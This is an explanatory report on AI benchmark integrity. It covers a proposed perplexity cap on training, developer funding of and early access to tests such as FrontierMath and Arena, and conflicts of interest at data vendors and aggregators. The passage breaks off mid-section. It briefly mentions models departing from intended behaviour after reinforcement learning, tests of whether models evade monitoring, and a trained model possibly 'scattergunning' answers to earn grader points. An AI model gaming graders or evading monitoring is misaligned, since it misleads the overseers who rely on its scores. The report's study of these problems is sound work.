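In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about a measure that could be used to decide which models a company may train. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed it on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). On 30 November OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed it as a shared standard for limiting how capable AI becomes.

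Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text it has not seen. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so lower is better. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called the pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. The developer then usually trains the model further with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for succeeding at tasks.

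Pachocki argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, and that other techniques mainly put this intelligence to use. He wants developers to agree on limits, using perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. He notes that publishing OpenAI's own figures gives competitors a clearer view of its position. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman also argue that cautious companies fall behind without shared rules. Their post did not propose a first limit or anyone to enforce it.

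Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the data, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. But he objected to basing a limit on loss, partly because loss does not reflect anything a model learns from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures Kaplan used for OpenAI's models.

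| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan also argued that a company could make its loss look worse with almost no downside, and that a cap would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that Kaplan thinks reinforcement learning carries a greater risk of models departing from what people intend, and that Anthropic has evidence that faulty training environments contributed to some recent incidents. He would add a score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

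The capability scores in this argument come from a developer's own test of its rival's models, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Reference notes titled *Epoch AI* describe most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's version as internal, so outsiders can't recompute the 149. Kaplan's point doesn't depend on the exact figure, though. Ivanov studied models that anyone can download and reached a similar conclusion in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among downloadable models with equal perplexity, capability still rose about half as fast as it did among the best downloadable models overall (52%, with a 95% confidence interval of 35–75%). If the same holds for the leading companies' models, a cap could slow progress by up to about half.

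In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) similarly say they would support even a simple perplexity limit, but think other proposals are better. To show how a developer could game the limit, they describe a model that never produces the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite because it gives zero probability to a letter that does occur. Real tricks would be subtler, and auditors would have to read the training code and data to find them. Kaplan also wants outside auditors working inside the companies.

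Outsiders can't yet tell which company a given limit would stop first. Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so the heights of the two published curves can't be compared. This also makes it hard to show whether either company chose a measure that favors it.

### Do developers' tests favour their own models?

In the results published at launch, OpenAI's model came first on HealthBench but not on GDPval. Two tests from one company can't establish a pattern, and there seems to be no systematic study of whether models rank higher on tests their developers built than on tests built by others.

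Such a study would have to compare a model's lead on its developer's own test with its lead on independent tests. On OpenAI's HealthBench, o3 was 8 points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. If o3 led by only 2 points on an independent medical test with similar questions and equal settings, the 6-point difference would need explaining. Because tests may use different scales, ranks across many models and many pairs of tests would be better evidence than one gap in points.

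If developers' models consistently scored better on their own companies' tests, that would not prove that anyone had rigged them. A company that cares about medicine will probably train its models on medical questions and also build a medical benchmark, so its model may lead because it is better at medicine. Swapping the grader or rerunning the test with the same tools and number of attempts for every model could show whether the advantage came from the scoring or the settings, but not whether the company chose the subject because its model was already good at it.

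Evidence about unpublished tests is the hardest to get. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing GDPval with Claude in first place, but outsiders don't know how many internal tests any developer has shelved, or which models were ahead on them. For outsiders to find out, developers would have to register each test and its comparison models before running it, then publish the result regardless of which model won.

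## What happens when a developer pays for a test or sees it early?

Developers also pay outside groups to build tests. The money can fund questions that few academic budgets would cover, and a good score on an outsider's test is more convincing than one on the developer's own. How convincing depends on who owns the questions and who has seen the answers, which readers often don't know. The best-documented case is FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark.

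### FrontierMath, from commission to apology

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems written by more than 60 mathematicians, in November 2024. Leading models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. The first version of the paper did not mention OpenAI. On 20 December, OpenAI announced o3 and said it had solved about 25%. A new version of the paper, released the same day, included an acknowledgment of OpenAI's support.

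The terms became public in January 2025, after complaints online. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a held-out set of 50, for which it would get only the problems. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions with anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which it requested before the November announcement and received in time for the o3 announcement.

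Many of the mathematicians had not known who was paying. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that they had signed non-disclosure agreements about the problems, and that most believed only Epoch AI would use their work. Some also objected to having helped a company make AI more capable. Epoch AI acknowledges that, even under the contract, it could have told contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said the organisation should have pushed harder for openness from the start. Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to make both public.

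Epoch AI has confirmed the undisclosed funding and access, but nobody has shown that OpenAI broke its verbal promise not to train on the problems. An OpenAI employee said the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. Outsiders can't check this, because they can't inspect the training data.

At launch, nobody could check o3's 25% against its score on problems with unseen solutions, because Epoch AI was still finalising the held-out set in January. When Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%. The gap does not show cheating either. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* points out that OpenAI's result came from a prerelease version, and that the number of problems in the benchmark had changed.

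### Scores on seen and unseen problems

Later models provide better evidence of whether access helps. In July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, and gave OpenAI 28 of the 48 unpublished ones. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 in at least one of two runs, including five that OpenAI had never received. If access had made no difference, about three of the eight would have come from the 20 problems OpenAI did not have.

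Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives separate scores for problems whose solutions OpenAI had and for those whose solutions it did not have.

| Problems | GPT-5.4 Pro's score where OpenAI had the solutions | Score where Epoch AI held them back |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

The first row shows the pattern we would expect if access helped, and the second shows the opposite pattern. Epoch AI reports that neither difference is statistically significant. With only 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, the gap would have to reach about 15 points to be significant at the 95% level. A held-out set this small could be used to detect heavy training on the answers, but probably not a five-point gain from them.

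OpenAI's access also seems to have improved the benchmark. OpenAI's testing found more errors than expected, according to a Chinese news report (henry, 2026, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*). Epoch AI then ran its own audit, using GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to flag suspect problems for mathematicians to review. The version it released in June 2026 corrected 135 problems and dropped 12 (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*). Still, a developer that holds the answers can dispute questions its own model fails, which its rivals can't do. Auditing the whole set with models from two companies reduces that advantage.

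In September 2026 Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated after OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that no model had solved before. OpenAI announced a score of 98% in *GPT-6 Astra*. The exact score was 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 unpublished problems in the revised Tier 4. OpenAI still had exclusive access to part of the benchmark, but this can explain little of the result, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 37 problems (90.2%) without such access.

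The held-out problems support the same conclusion. Epoch AI had withheld 20 problems from OpenAI before the revision, which removed seven problems from Tier 4. Even if all seven were among those 20, Astra must have solved at least 12 problems that OpenAI had never been given, assuming Epoch AI did not hand over any of the 20.

The last problem to be solved is harder to interpret. Its author, Jay Pantone, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was quite close to his own. The result is impressive if Epoch AI had held the problem back, but less so if OpenAI had the solution, and henry does not say which.

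### Arena and the best of 27

A developer can also benefit from early access without training on what it sees, by testing several versions of a model and releasing the one that scores best. The main evidence comes from Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, where users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that sets the scores so that the gap between two models' scores predicts how often one beats the other. A model with a 100-point lead is expected to win about 64% of the time.

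In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined several sources of data covering 2 million of these contests and 243 models from 42 providers. They also collected 5,800 contests themselves between January and March 2025 to identify unreleased models competing under other names. They found 27 from Meta, all entered shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had 16 more on Arena's image leaderboard. Providers did not have to publish the scores of these unreleased models.

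Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if every variant is equally good, because the top score usually belongs to a variant that was lucky with its votes. If the 27 variants have the same true score and their measured scores are normally distributed around it, the highest is expected to be about 2 standard deviations too high. Singh and colleagues report margins of error of around ±20 points for the variants they entered themselves, which implies a standard deviation of about 10.

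| Equally good variants tested | Expected excess of the best score, in standard deviations | In points, if one standard deviation is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |

A 20-point lead is a small advantage in quality, equal to a win rate of about 53%, but it can still matter in a crowded ranking. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one of their own models without telling Arena, and the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

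Singh and colleagues also simulated variants that differed in quality, but the paper reports inconsistent results. The gain is about 100 points from testing 10 variants in a summary, but about 50 points from testing 20 in the main text. Both gains are much larger than luck alone would produce with errors of 10 points, so most of the simulated gain must come from real differences between the variants.

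Arena's operators similarly objected in their reply that the simulation treated real differences between models as luck. They also said that Arena published only the score of the model a provider released, and that one company's choice to run more tests was not unfair to the others. They are right that finding the version people like best is not in itself a statistical error, and the effect of luck fades as the chosen model collects new votes after release. But a company that can try 27 versions has an advantage over one that tries a single version, and the ranking does not show how many each company tried. Singh and colleagues saw no private tests by academic laboratories and inferred that only some providers knew the option existed. That inference is weaker, since a university group may have had only one model to test.

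In April 2025 Meta advertised an Arena score of 1,417 for Llama 4 Maverick, which put it in second place. The score belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version people could download. The votes had measured the experimental version properly, so collecting more of them would not have solved the problem. Arena's operators said that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and when they added the downloadable version, it ranked around 32nd.

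Taking part in Arena also gives developers data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI received 19.2% and 20.4% of all test prompts, respectively, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received a combined 29.7%. They also trained models on mixtures containing different amounts of such data. Raising its share from 0 to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test made from similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Performance on other tasks improved little. The experiment shows that developers could tune a model to the tastes of Arena's voters, but it doesn't show that any developer did so.

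Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, an AI developer whose models compete on Arena. They disclose this and say the study began because one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in fewer contests than its rivals. This conflict of interest is a reason to check their choice of comparisons, but it doesn't invalidate the finding about the 27 variants.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" recommends that Arena permanently publish every score and limit each provider to, for example, three private variants at a time. If the variants are equally good, testing three instead of 27 would cut the amount by which the best score is expected to overstate the model's ability from about 20 points to 8. Publishing every score matters more than the limit, because a provider could get around the limit by testing nine batches of three.

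### Grants to outside evaluators

A grant usually gives a developer less control than a commission like FrontierMath, because the recipient normally keeps the test. In July 2024 Anthropic invited outside organisations to apply for funding to build evaluations. It gave priority to tests of the dangers its safety policy covers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It also wanted tests of advanced abilities and better tools for building evaluations. Applicants could work with Anthropic's specialists.

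There seems to be no public account of which groups Anthropic paid, how much they received or what they built, so it is hard to say whether the programme produced tests that other developers use, or whether Anthropic turned down proposals that might have embarrassed it. The conflict of interest differs somewhat from the usual one because a high score on a test of dangerous abilities is bad news for the developer. A funder that wanted to avoid stricter safeguards would prefer a test that its models score low on. A list of grants and rejected topics would help outsiders look for signs of this preference.

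Developers also support evaluators with fellowships, free use of their models and access before release. For example, Epoch AI tested GPT-5.4 before its launch, and a lead author on the evaluation-ecosystem study by Dave and colleagues holds a Microsoft Research fellowship. An evaluator that depends on such support may hesitate to publish something the developer would dislike, even though the support does not give the developer ownership of any questions.

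### Disclosure and held-out questions

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. Epoch AI's report on GPT-5.4 states how many problems and solutions OpenAI had in each tier, so readers can compare the scores. But disclosure does not take the answers away from OpenAI or give them to anyone else. It also comes too late for contributors who learn about the funding only after handing over their work.

Keeping questions secret addresses access more directly, but people then have to trust whoever keeps them. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private and making its design public. The content is the questions, the answer key and the scoring rules, while the design covers what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. The College Board does roughly this with the SAT, the American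 university entrance test. It keeps the questions in current use secret but publishes the test's specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

Truong and colleagues base part of their argument on economic theory. A developer that knows exactly how a benchmark weights each skill can concentrate on whatever earns the most points, while one that doesn't know has reason to spread its effort, especially if it dislikes risk. The theory depends on assumptions about what each side knows, and they acknowledge that openness can be better when developers respond to a known test by really improving. They also describe two opposing positions. Some people want everything published because hidden parts favour those with special access, and they would deal with contamination by constantly adding new questions. Others want nearly everything kept secret because models can memorise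 so much.

An evaluator who tests a model through the developer's API sends the developer every question in full, and the developer may log them. Running a held-out test can therefore leak it.

The FrontierMath case exposes a gap in the proposal. The benchmark's content was private, but one developer had most of it. A benchmark's public design should therefore include a list of everyone who has seen the questions and the date each of them did.

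Hiding questions can also change what a benchmark rewards. Dave and colleagues compared fully public with fully private benchmarks in a simulation of the evaluation ecosystem, in which six developers compete over 40 monthly rounds. Each model has a level of ability in each of six areas, such as reasoning, coding and knowledge. A benchmark's score is a weighted average of these abilities. User satisfaction depends on the same abilities, weighted by what users need.

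Making all the questions private narrowed the gap between score and user satisfaction on 10 of the 13 benchmarks and widened it on three, which tested instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The results differ because the simulation assumes that hidden questions reward a somewhat different mix of abilities from public ones, so some of the credit moves from a benchmark's main ability to others. If the models are weaker at those other abilities, their scores fall, which brings an inflated score closer to what users experience. Scores rise if the models are stronger at them, even though the models are no more useful than before.

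Suppose a simplified version of the clinical benchmark tests only medical knowledge and reasoning. The public test counts knowledge for 65% of the score and reasoning for 35%, and the hidden questions reverse those weights. A model that rates 50 out of 100 for knowledge and 80 for reasoning would score 60.5 on the public test and 69.5 on the hidden questions, but it would be no more useful to doctors who need a knowledgeable assistant.

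The three exceptions were stable from run to run, and the pattern disappeared when the hidden questions used the same weights as the public ones. But the researchers chose the weights themselves. In runs where simple rules, not language models, made the companies' decisions, the clinical and legal gaps never widened when the researchers added a test of specialist knowledge at the start. At least 93% of the change in the gap in the rule-based runs came directly from the new scoring weights, and very little came from companies changing what they worked on. The simulation therefore mostly shows what follows from an assumption about hidden questions, and Dave and colleagues present it only as a source of hypotheses. One could test the assumption on a real benchmark by checking whether its public and hidden questions reward the same skills.

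### Custody and equal access

Another remedy is to give the questions to a third party that no developer controls. NIST does this for face recognition. Any company may submit software, which NIST runs on images that it keeps secret, often even after the test is over. Because NIST runs the software itself, it never has to send the images to the companies. Developers of leading AI models usually offer access through an API instead, so the tester has to send them the questions.

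An evaluator can limit the damage by using each question only once. First Proof (2026) is a project that tests AI on research mathematics. Between 2 and 5 October, it gave five systems 24 hours each to work on ten problems. Thirty experts then graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them. On 14 October the project published the problems, solutions, referees' reports, costs and system logs. The questions had to stay secret only briefly, and outsiders can check the grading. But every round needs new problems and another panel of experts, and ten problems are too few to distinguish between systems of similar ability.

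Epoch AI has tried equal access with a newer benchmark of problems that mathematicians have failed to solve. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, supported it with a grant, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, which announced the first 14 problems. The problems are public, but Epoch AI charges for access to the programs that check proposed solutions. It promises to offer this access uniformly and never exclusively to one buyer. That removes the special position OpenAI had with the original FrontierMath, but a fee still favours well-funded laboratories, and the income may give Epoch AI a reason to please its customers.

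Unsolved problems also have no answer key to leak. Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 open questions for *FrontierMath Erdős* from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two and the other four systems solved none. This approach requires problems whose answers a computer can check without an answer key, which are common in mathematics and rare in medicine or law.

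## Why do companies that sell training data run leaderboards?

Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor pay people to write and grade examples of good work, and sell the results to AI developers, which train models on them. An example might be a question about a contract, the files needed to answer it, and a rubric listing what a good answer must contain. A developer can use the same package to train or test a model. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, has said that evaluation and training ultimately use the same type of data. A data company therefore already has the experts and software to make a benchmark, and mainly has to keep some tasks out of what it sells. The company benefits because the leaderboard shows developers which tasks their models still fail.

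The same work can produce both training data and a test. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, OpenAI hired freelancers and then Surge to write the problems, and had workers solve them again as a check. It published the full set in 2021, with about 7,500 problems for training and 1,000 for testing. Leading models have long scored close to the maximum on the test.

### Humanity's Last Exam

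Scale built Humanity's Last Exam with the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2026) describes how nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions wrote the questions. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Contributors could also become co-authors of the paper, and for most of the 2,500 public questions, co-authorship was the only reward.

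Contributors had to try each question on several leading models, and the organisers rejected any the models could answer. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models could not answer. Reviewers with graduate degrees helped improve these and narrow them to 6,000 candidates, from which organisers and experts chose the final set. In April 2025 the builders removed questions that were easy to answer with a web search and errors that the public had reported, according to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*.

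This filter lowered the early scores. GPT-4o got 2.7% and o1 got 8.0%, and Phan and colleagues acknowledge that such low scores are partly by design. The filter also puts the models used for filtering at a disadvantage, because it removes questions they can answer and keeps some that only other models can answer.

Scores have since risen a lot. Mercor tests models on the 2,158 questions that need no image, and its *APEX Benchmarks* shows Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 in first place in November 2026, with 57.9%. Scale's leaderboard now features a newer version, Diamond, on which the best score in October was 60.6%. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which explains how the company compares models, also includes Diamond in its current index and lists the original exam as a legacy test.

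The organisers also kept a held-out set, to check whether developers had trained their models on the public questions.

### Scale's private leaderboards

Scale launched its SEAL leaderboards, named after its Safety, Evaluations, and Alignment Lab, in May 2024. Scale AI's *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024) called the company a third-party evaluator and said its private datasets "can't be gamed". Truong and colleagues rated SEAL high for keeping its content private, but low to moderate for making its design public. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the questions suit one of Scale's customers.

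Scale now publishes more than 20 benchmarks, some with private questions and some with open ones. Its leaderboard site, Scale Labs, has a rule that a model can be listed only the first time its developer encounters the prompts, since the developer may log them. But the finance leaderboard lists three Muse models, including versions 1.1 and 1.3 of Muse Spark. Scale must have changed the questions between model versions, exempted that test or applied the rule loosely.

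### Mercor's APEX tests

*The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (Vidgen, Fennelly and colleagues, 2025) introduced 200 tasks in investment banking, management consulting, law and primary medical care. Mercor said it had spent more than $500,000 on them, or at least $2,500 per task. The experts who wrote the tasks averaged about seven years' professional experience. The advisers included former US Treasury Secretary Larry Summers and the cardiologist Eric Topol, according to Fortune (2025). A language model marks the answers against the experts' rubrics. The current version, APEX-1, has 400 tasks that Mercor keeps hidden (Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index*), and Google's Gemini 4 Argon leads it with 81.1%.

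*APEX–Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of longer jobs that Mercor added in January 2026. Professionals spent five to ten days building each of 33 "worlds", invented projects with an average of 166 files, and then wrote 480 tasks that use the files. One task is to determine whether a company's payments to shareholders complied with tax law.

Mercor published all 480 tasks with reference answers and forbids training on them, though it would struggle to detect a breach. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* describes the entire dataset as open in one place and the full task set as private in another. The two statements may refer to different versions, since Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* now lists 240 tasks.

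Gemini 4 Carbon leads Mercor's APEX-Agents leaderboard with 84.2%. The score is the average share of rubric criteria a model meets, so Gemini 4 Carbon completed at most 84.2% of the tasks in full, and probably fewer.

### Training environments and the seller's own test

Of the products these companies sell, training environments are the most similar to benchmarks. A model attempts a task many times, software scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. A benchmark task needs the same files, tools and scoring, so the main difference is whether the developer may train on the task.

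Developers rarely publish what they spend on training environments, but in September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. Mercor now offers more than 50,000 ready-made training tasks in over 30 fields, and advertises them on the same page as its leaderboards.

Mercor has also measured how much its training tasks improve scores on its own benchmark, APEX-Agents. *Expert data drives model performance* (Foody, Vidgen and Robinson, 2026) reports that the company Applied Compute trained GLM 4.6, an open model, on 874 Mercor tasks. The share of the benchmark's 480 tasks that the model completed nearly doubled from 3.8%, rising from about 18 tasks to just under 36.

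A month later, Applied Compute trained GLM-4.7 on almost 2,000 tasks. The resulting model completed 26.6% of the corporate law tasks and ranked first in that category, as Foody, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents*.

In the January experiment, none of the training tasks or worlds appeared in the benchmark, so the gain did not come from memorising answers. The model may have become better at professional work or learned what Mercor's rubrics reward. Mercor (2026) argues that the improvement was real, because the second model also did better on a test of tool use and on OpenAI's GDPval. Those results are useful evidence, but they come from the company that sells the training data.

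The model's final answers on APEX-Agents had also become about three times as long. Foody and colleagues thought this increase was moderate enough to suggest that the model was not "scattergunning" (listing many possible answers in the hope that one would earn the point). In September 2026, however, Mercor changed its automatic grader to handle scattergunning correctly (Mercor, 2026). Regrading the February answers with the new grader would show whether the old one had inflated the gain.

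Mercor has since trained a larger model and released the full training script, which makes the work easier to check (*Training frontier knowledge work agents*, 2026). A more informative experiment would train one copy of a model on Mercor's tasks and another on a competitor's, then test both on benchmarks that neither company made.

### A low score as an advertisement

A company that sells training data benefits when its test exposes a weakness in a model, because it can sell data to fix that weakness. Mercor also adds its own tasks to other people's benchmarks.

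| Benchmark | Model | Score on the public tasks | Score on Mercor's extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Fable 5 | 95.9% | 78.7% |
| GDPval | Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.3% | 75.8% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | GPT-6 Astra | 87.5% | 60.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Opus 5 | 52.0% | 61.0% |

The last column appears to cover only Mercor's added tasks. If it covered all 550 tasks in the extended SWE-bench, Fable 5 could not have scored below 87%.

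The drops may mean that models had seen the public questions, or that Mercor wrote harder ones. Scores rose on Mercor's additions to Humanity's Last Exam, so its questions don't always match the difficulty of the originals. Either way, a developer worried by a low score can buy more expert tasks from Mercor.

Mercor's own experiments show that a developer can improve its APEX-Agents score by buying Mercor's data. This gives customers an advantage over other developers, though a fair one if the data teaches skills that users need. Mercor's main safeguard is to keep training and test tasks separate, which prevents copying but does not remove this advantage. Nobody seems to have shown that Mercor designed a test around data it wanted to sell.

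### Ranking one's customers

ICLR Blogposts' *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* points out that Scale named OpenAI and Cohere as customers while ranking their models. Mercor has said it supplies every top AI company. If all the leading developers are customers, favouring customers in general would not change how they rank against each other, but it would hurt developers that buy little or nothing. A seller could still favour its biggest customers.

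Bias could also arise even if nobody intends to please a customer, when the same people write a model's training examples and later judge its answers. The ICLR post simulates this by using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of two companies' staff. Each answered 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then compared the two trained models' replies to about 800 new questions. Claude preferred the Claude-trained model's replies 61% of the time, while GPT-4o preferred them 49% of the time.

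Changing the judge therefore moved the result by about 12 percentage points. The effect would probably be smaller in a real company, because many people with different tastes would write and grade the examples. The choice of judge also matters much less for a test like Humanity's Last Exam, where each question has a fixed answer.

There seems to be no documented case of Scale or Mercor changing a result to please a customer. Google's best model came fourth on an engineering test that Mercor built in partnership with Google, which is some evidence against favoritism. It scored 40.6%, compared with 48.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

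Scale cites its private data as a safeguard, but this doesn't address Scale's own incentives. The ICLR post proposes that evaluators publicly disclose their financial ties to developers. It also suggests barriers, like those at financial firms, between the staff who sell data and the staff who run tests.

### Meta's stake in Scale

In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale for about $14 billion and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's AI work. Scale said it would remain independent. It still ranks Meta's models against its rivals' models, and in October 2026 Meta's Muse models led at least five of the 19 leaderboards on Scale's site. They took all three top places shown for finance and all three for law. The site does not mention Meta's stake beside these results.

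Mercor's results are a partial check on Scale's, because Meta's stake in Scale gives Mercor no reason to favour Meta. Meta's Muse models also do well in Mercor's tests, but Gemini 4 Argon leads Mercor's run of a large legal benchmark, with Muse Wonder 1.0 second. Scale and Mercor test different tasks, so the difference in rankings doesn't show that Scale favoured Meta.

Scale and its competitor Mercor also both run SWE Atlas Codebase QnA, Scale's test of how well models understand software. Meta owns part of Scale, but on this test its Muse models do better on Mercor's leaderboard, where Muse Wonder comes first and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 fifth. On Scale's, Opus 5 comes first and no Muse model is in the top three. The difference may be because Scale ran Opus 5 in Anthropic's own coding tool, while Mercor uses the same harness for every model.

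Meta's stake in Scale could cause harm, but none has been documented. Outsiders can rerun Scale's open tests, but they have to trust that Scale doesn't share the questions in its private tests with Meta, its largest shareholder.

### Surge's attack on Arena

Commercial evaluators also criticise one another. Surge AI published a fierce attack on Arena, the leaderboard based on users' votes. Surge argues that voters skim answers for a couple of seconds and reward length, bold type and emojis over accuracy. It reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Critics had already faulted Arena for letting developers test many versions of a model privately.

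In one of Surge's examples, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan was the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, so the answer the voter chose was wrong.

Surge's 52% rate of disagreement with Arena's voters is less informative than it looks. If the voters had chosen at random and there were no ties, Surge would have disagreed with about half of them, so the figure implies that the votes contained almost no information about quality. That would be a remarkable finding if the 500 votes were a random sample and the reviewers did not know which answer had won. Some disagreement is also normal. The experts who graded GDPval agreed with one another only 71% of the time.

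Surge's broader argument is stronger, because careless voting does more damage when the voters share a bias. Suppose 20% of voters read carefully and choose the better model's answer 70% of the time, while the other 80% click at random. The better model still wins 54% of the votes, and with enough votes it will rank higher. But if the careless voters choose the longer answer 60% of the time, and the worse model writes longer answers, the worse model wins 54%, and collecting more votes only makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

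Arena applies statistical corrections for features such as length. These can remove much of a consistent preference for long answers, so Surge goes too far in dismissing the corrections as an attempt to get rigorous results from bad data. But they can't identify which answers contain convincing false statements.

Surge sells the work of paid, selected experts, so it has an obvious interest in arguing against Arena's use of unpaid volunteers. But its competitor Scale launched a voting leaderboard in September 2025, SEAL Showdown, whose contributors are also unpaid (Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025)). Surge is still right that the cake pans are different sizes, but its interest is a good reason for people whom neither company pays to repeat the 500-vote review.

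## Who runs the same tests on every model, and who pays them?

Aggregators run the same tests on many developers' models and publish the comparison. This avoids the problem with the announcements of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, whose developers used different numbers of SWE-bench problems. If one evaluator gives every model the same questions, tools and number of attempts, a difference in scores is more likely to come from the models. Developers also can't leave out a test that went badly.

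The evaluator still chooses the tests, their weights and the harness, and these choices can suit some models better than others even when every model is treated the same. On the software test that both Scale and Mercor run, Mercor compares models more fairly because it uses a single harness. But Scale ran Claude in Anthropic's own coding tool, so its result may be more useful to a buyer who plans to use Claude there.

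### How Artificial Analysis builds its index

Artificial Analysis, a San Francisco company run by two former consultants, Micah Hill-Smith and George Cameron, has tested more than 500 models, according to its own *The benchmark of AI*. Its best-known product, the Intelligence Index, combines several tests into one number. Version 5, from late October 2026, covers four areas that count for 25% each.

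| Area | Test | Tasks | Weight | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase (long office projects) | 91 | 15% | Yes |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA (automating business software) | 657 | 5% | Yes |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf (questions about long documents) | 100 | 5% | No |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | 15% | Yes |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 10% | No |
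| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 70 | 15% | No |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset (physics research problems) | 40 | 10% | Yes |
| General | AA-Omniscience (factual questions) | 3,000 | 15% | Yes |
| General | HLE-Diamond (very hard academic questions) | 1,000 | 10% | No |

The private tests make up 60% of the index. Their share was 20% until September 2026, when Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled it to 40% in an interim update to make the index harder for developers to game. That update also dropped GPQA Diamond, which had become saturated. SciCode and AA-LCR are already on the company's list of legacy tests, although it had just repaired their grading.

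"Private" covers different degrees of secrecy. In September, Artificial Analysis counted CritPt's solutions as held-out material, but not its problems. If that is still true, 10 of the 60 percentage points depend on problems that developers can read and could hire physicists to solve.

Artificial Analysis wrote AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience, which make up 30% of the index. It also scores these tests and keeps them secret, so outsiders can't check whether the questions are any good. Another 15% comes from GDP.pdf, which Surge made, and HLE-Diamond, which is drawn from a test that Scale helped build, Humanity's Last Exam. Surge and Scale both sell training data. An independent evaluator's results can therefore still reflect the bias of whoever wrote the questions.

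### What the weights decide

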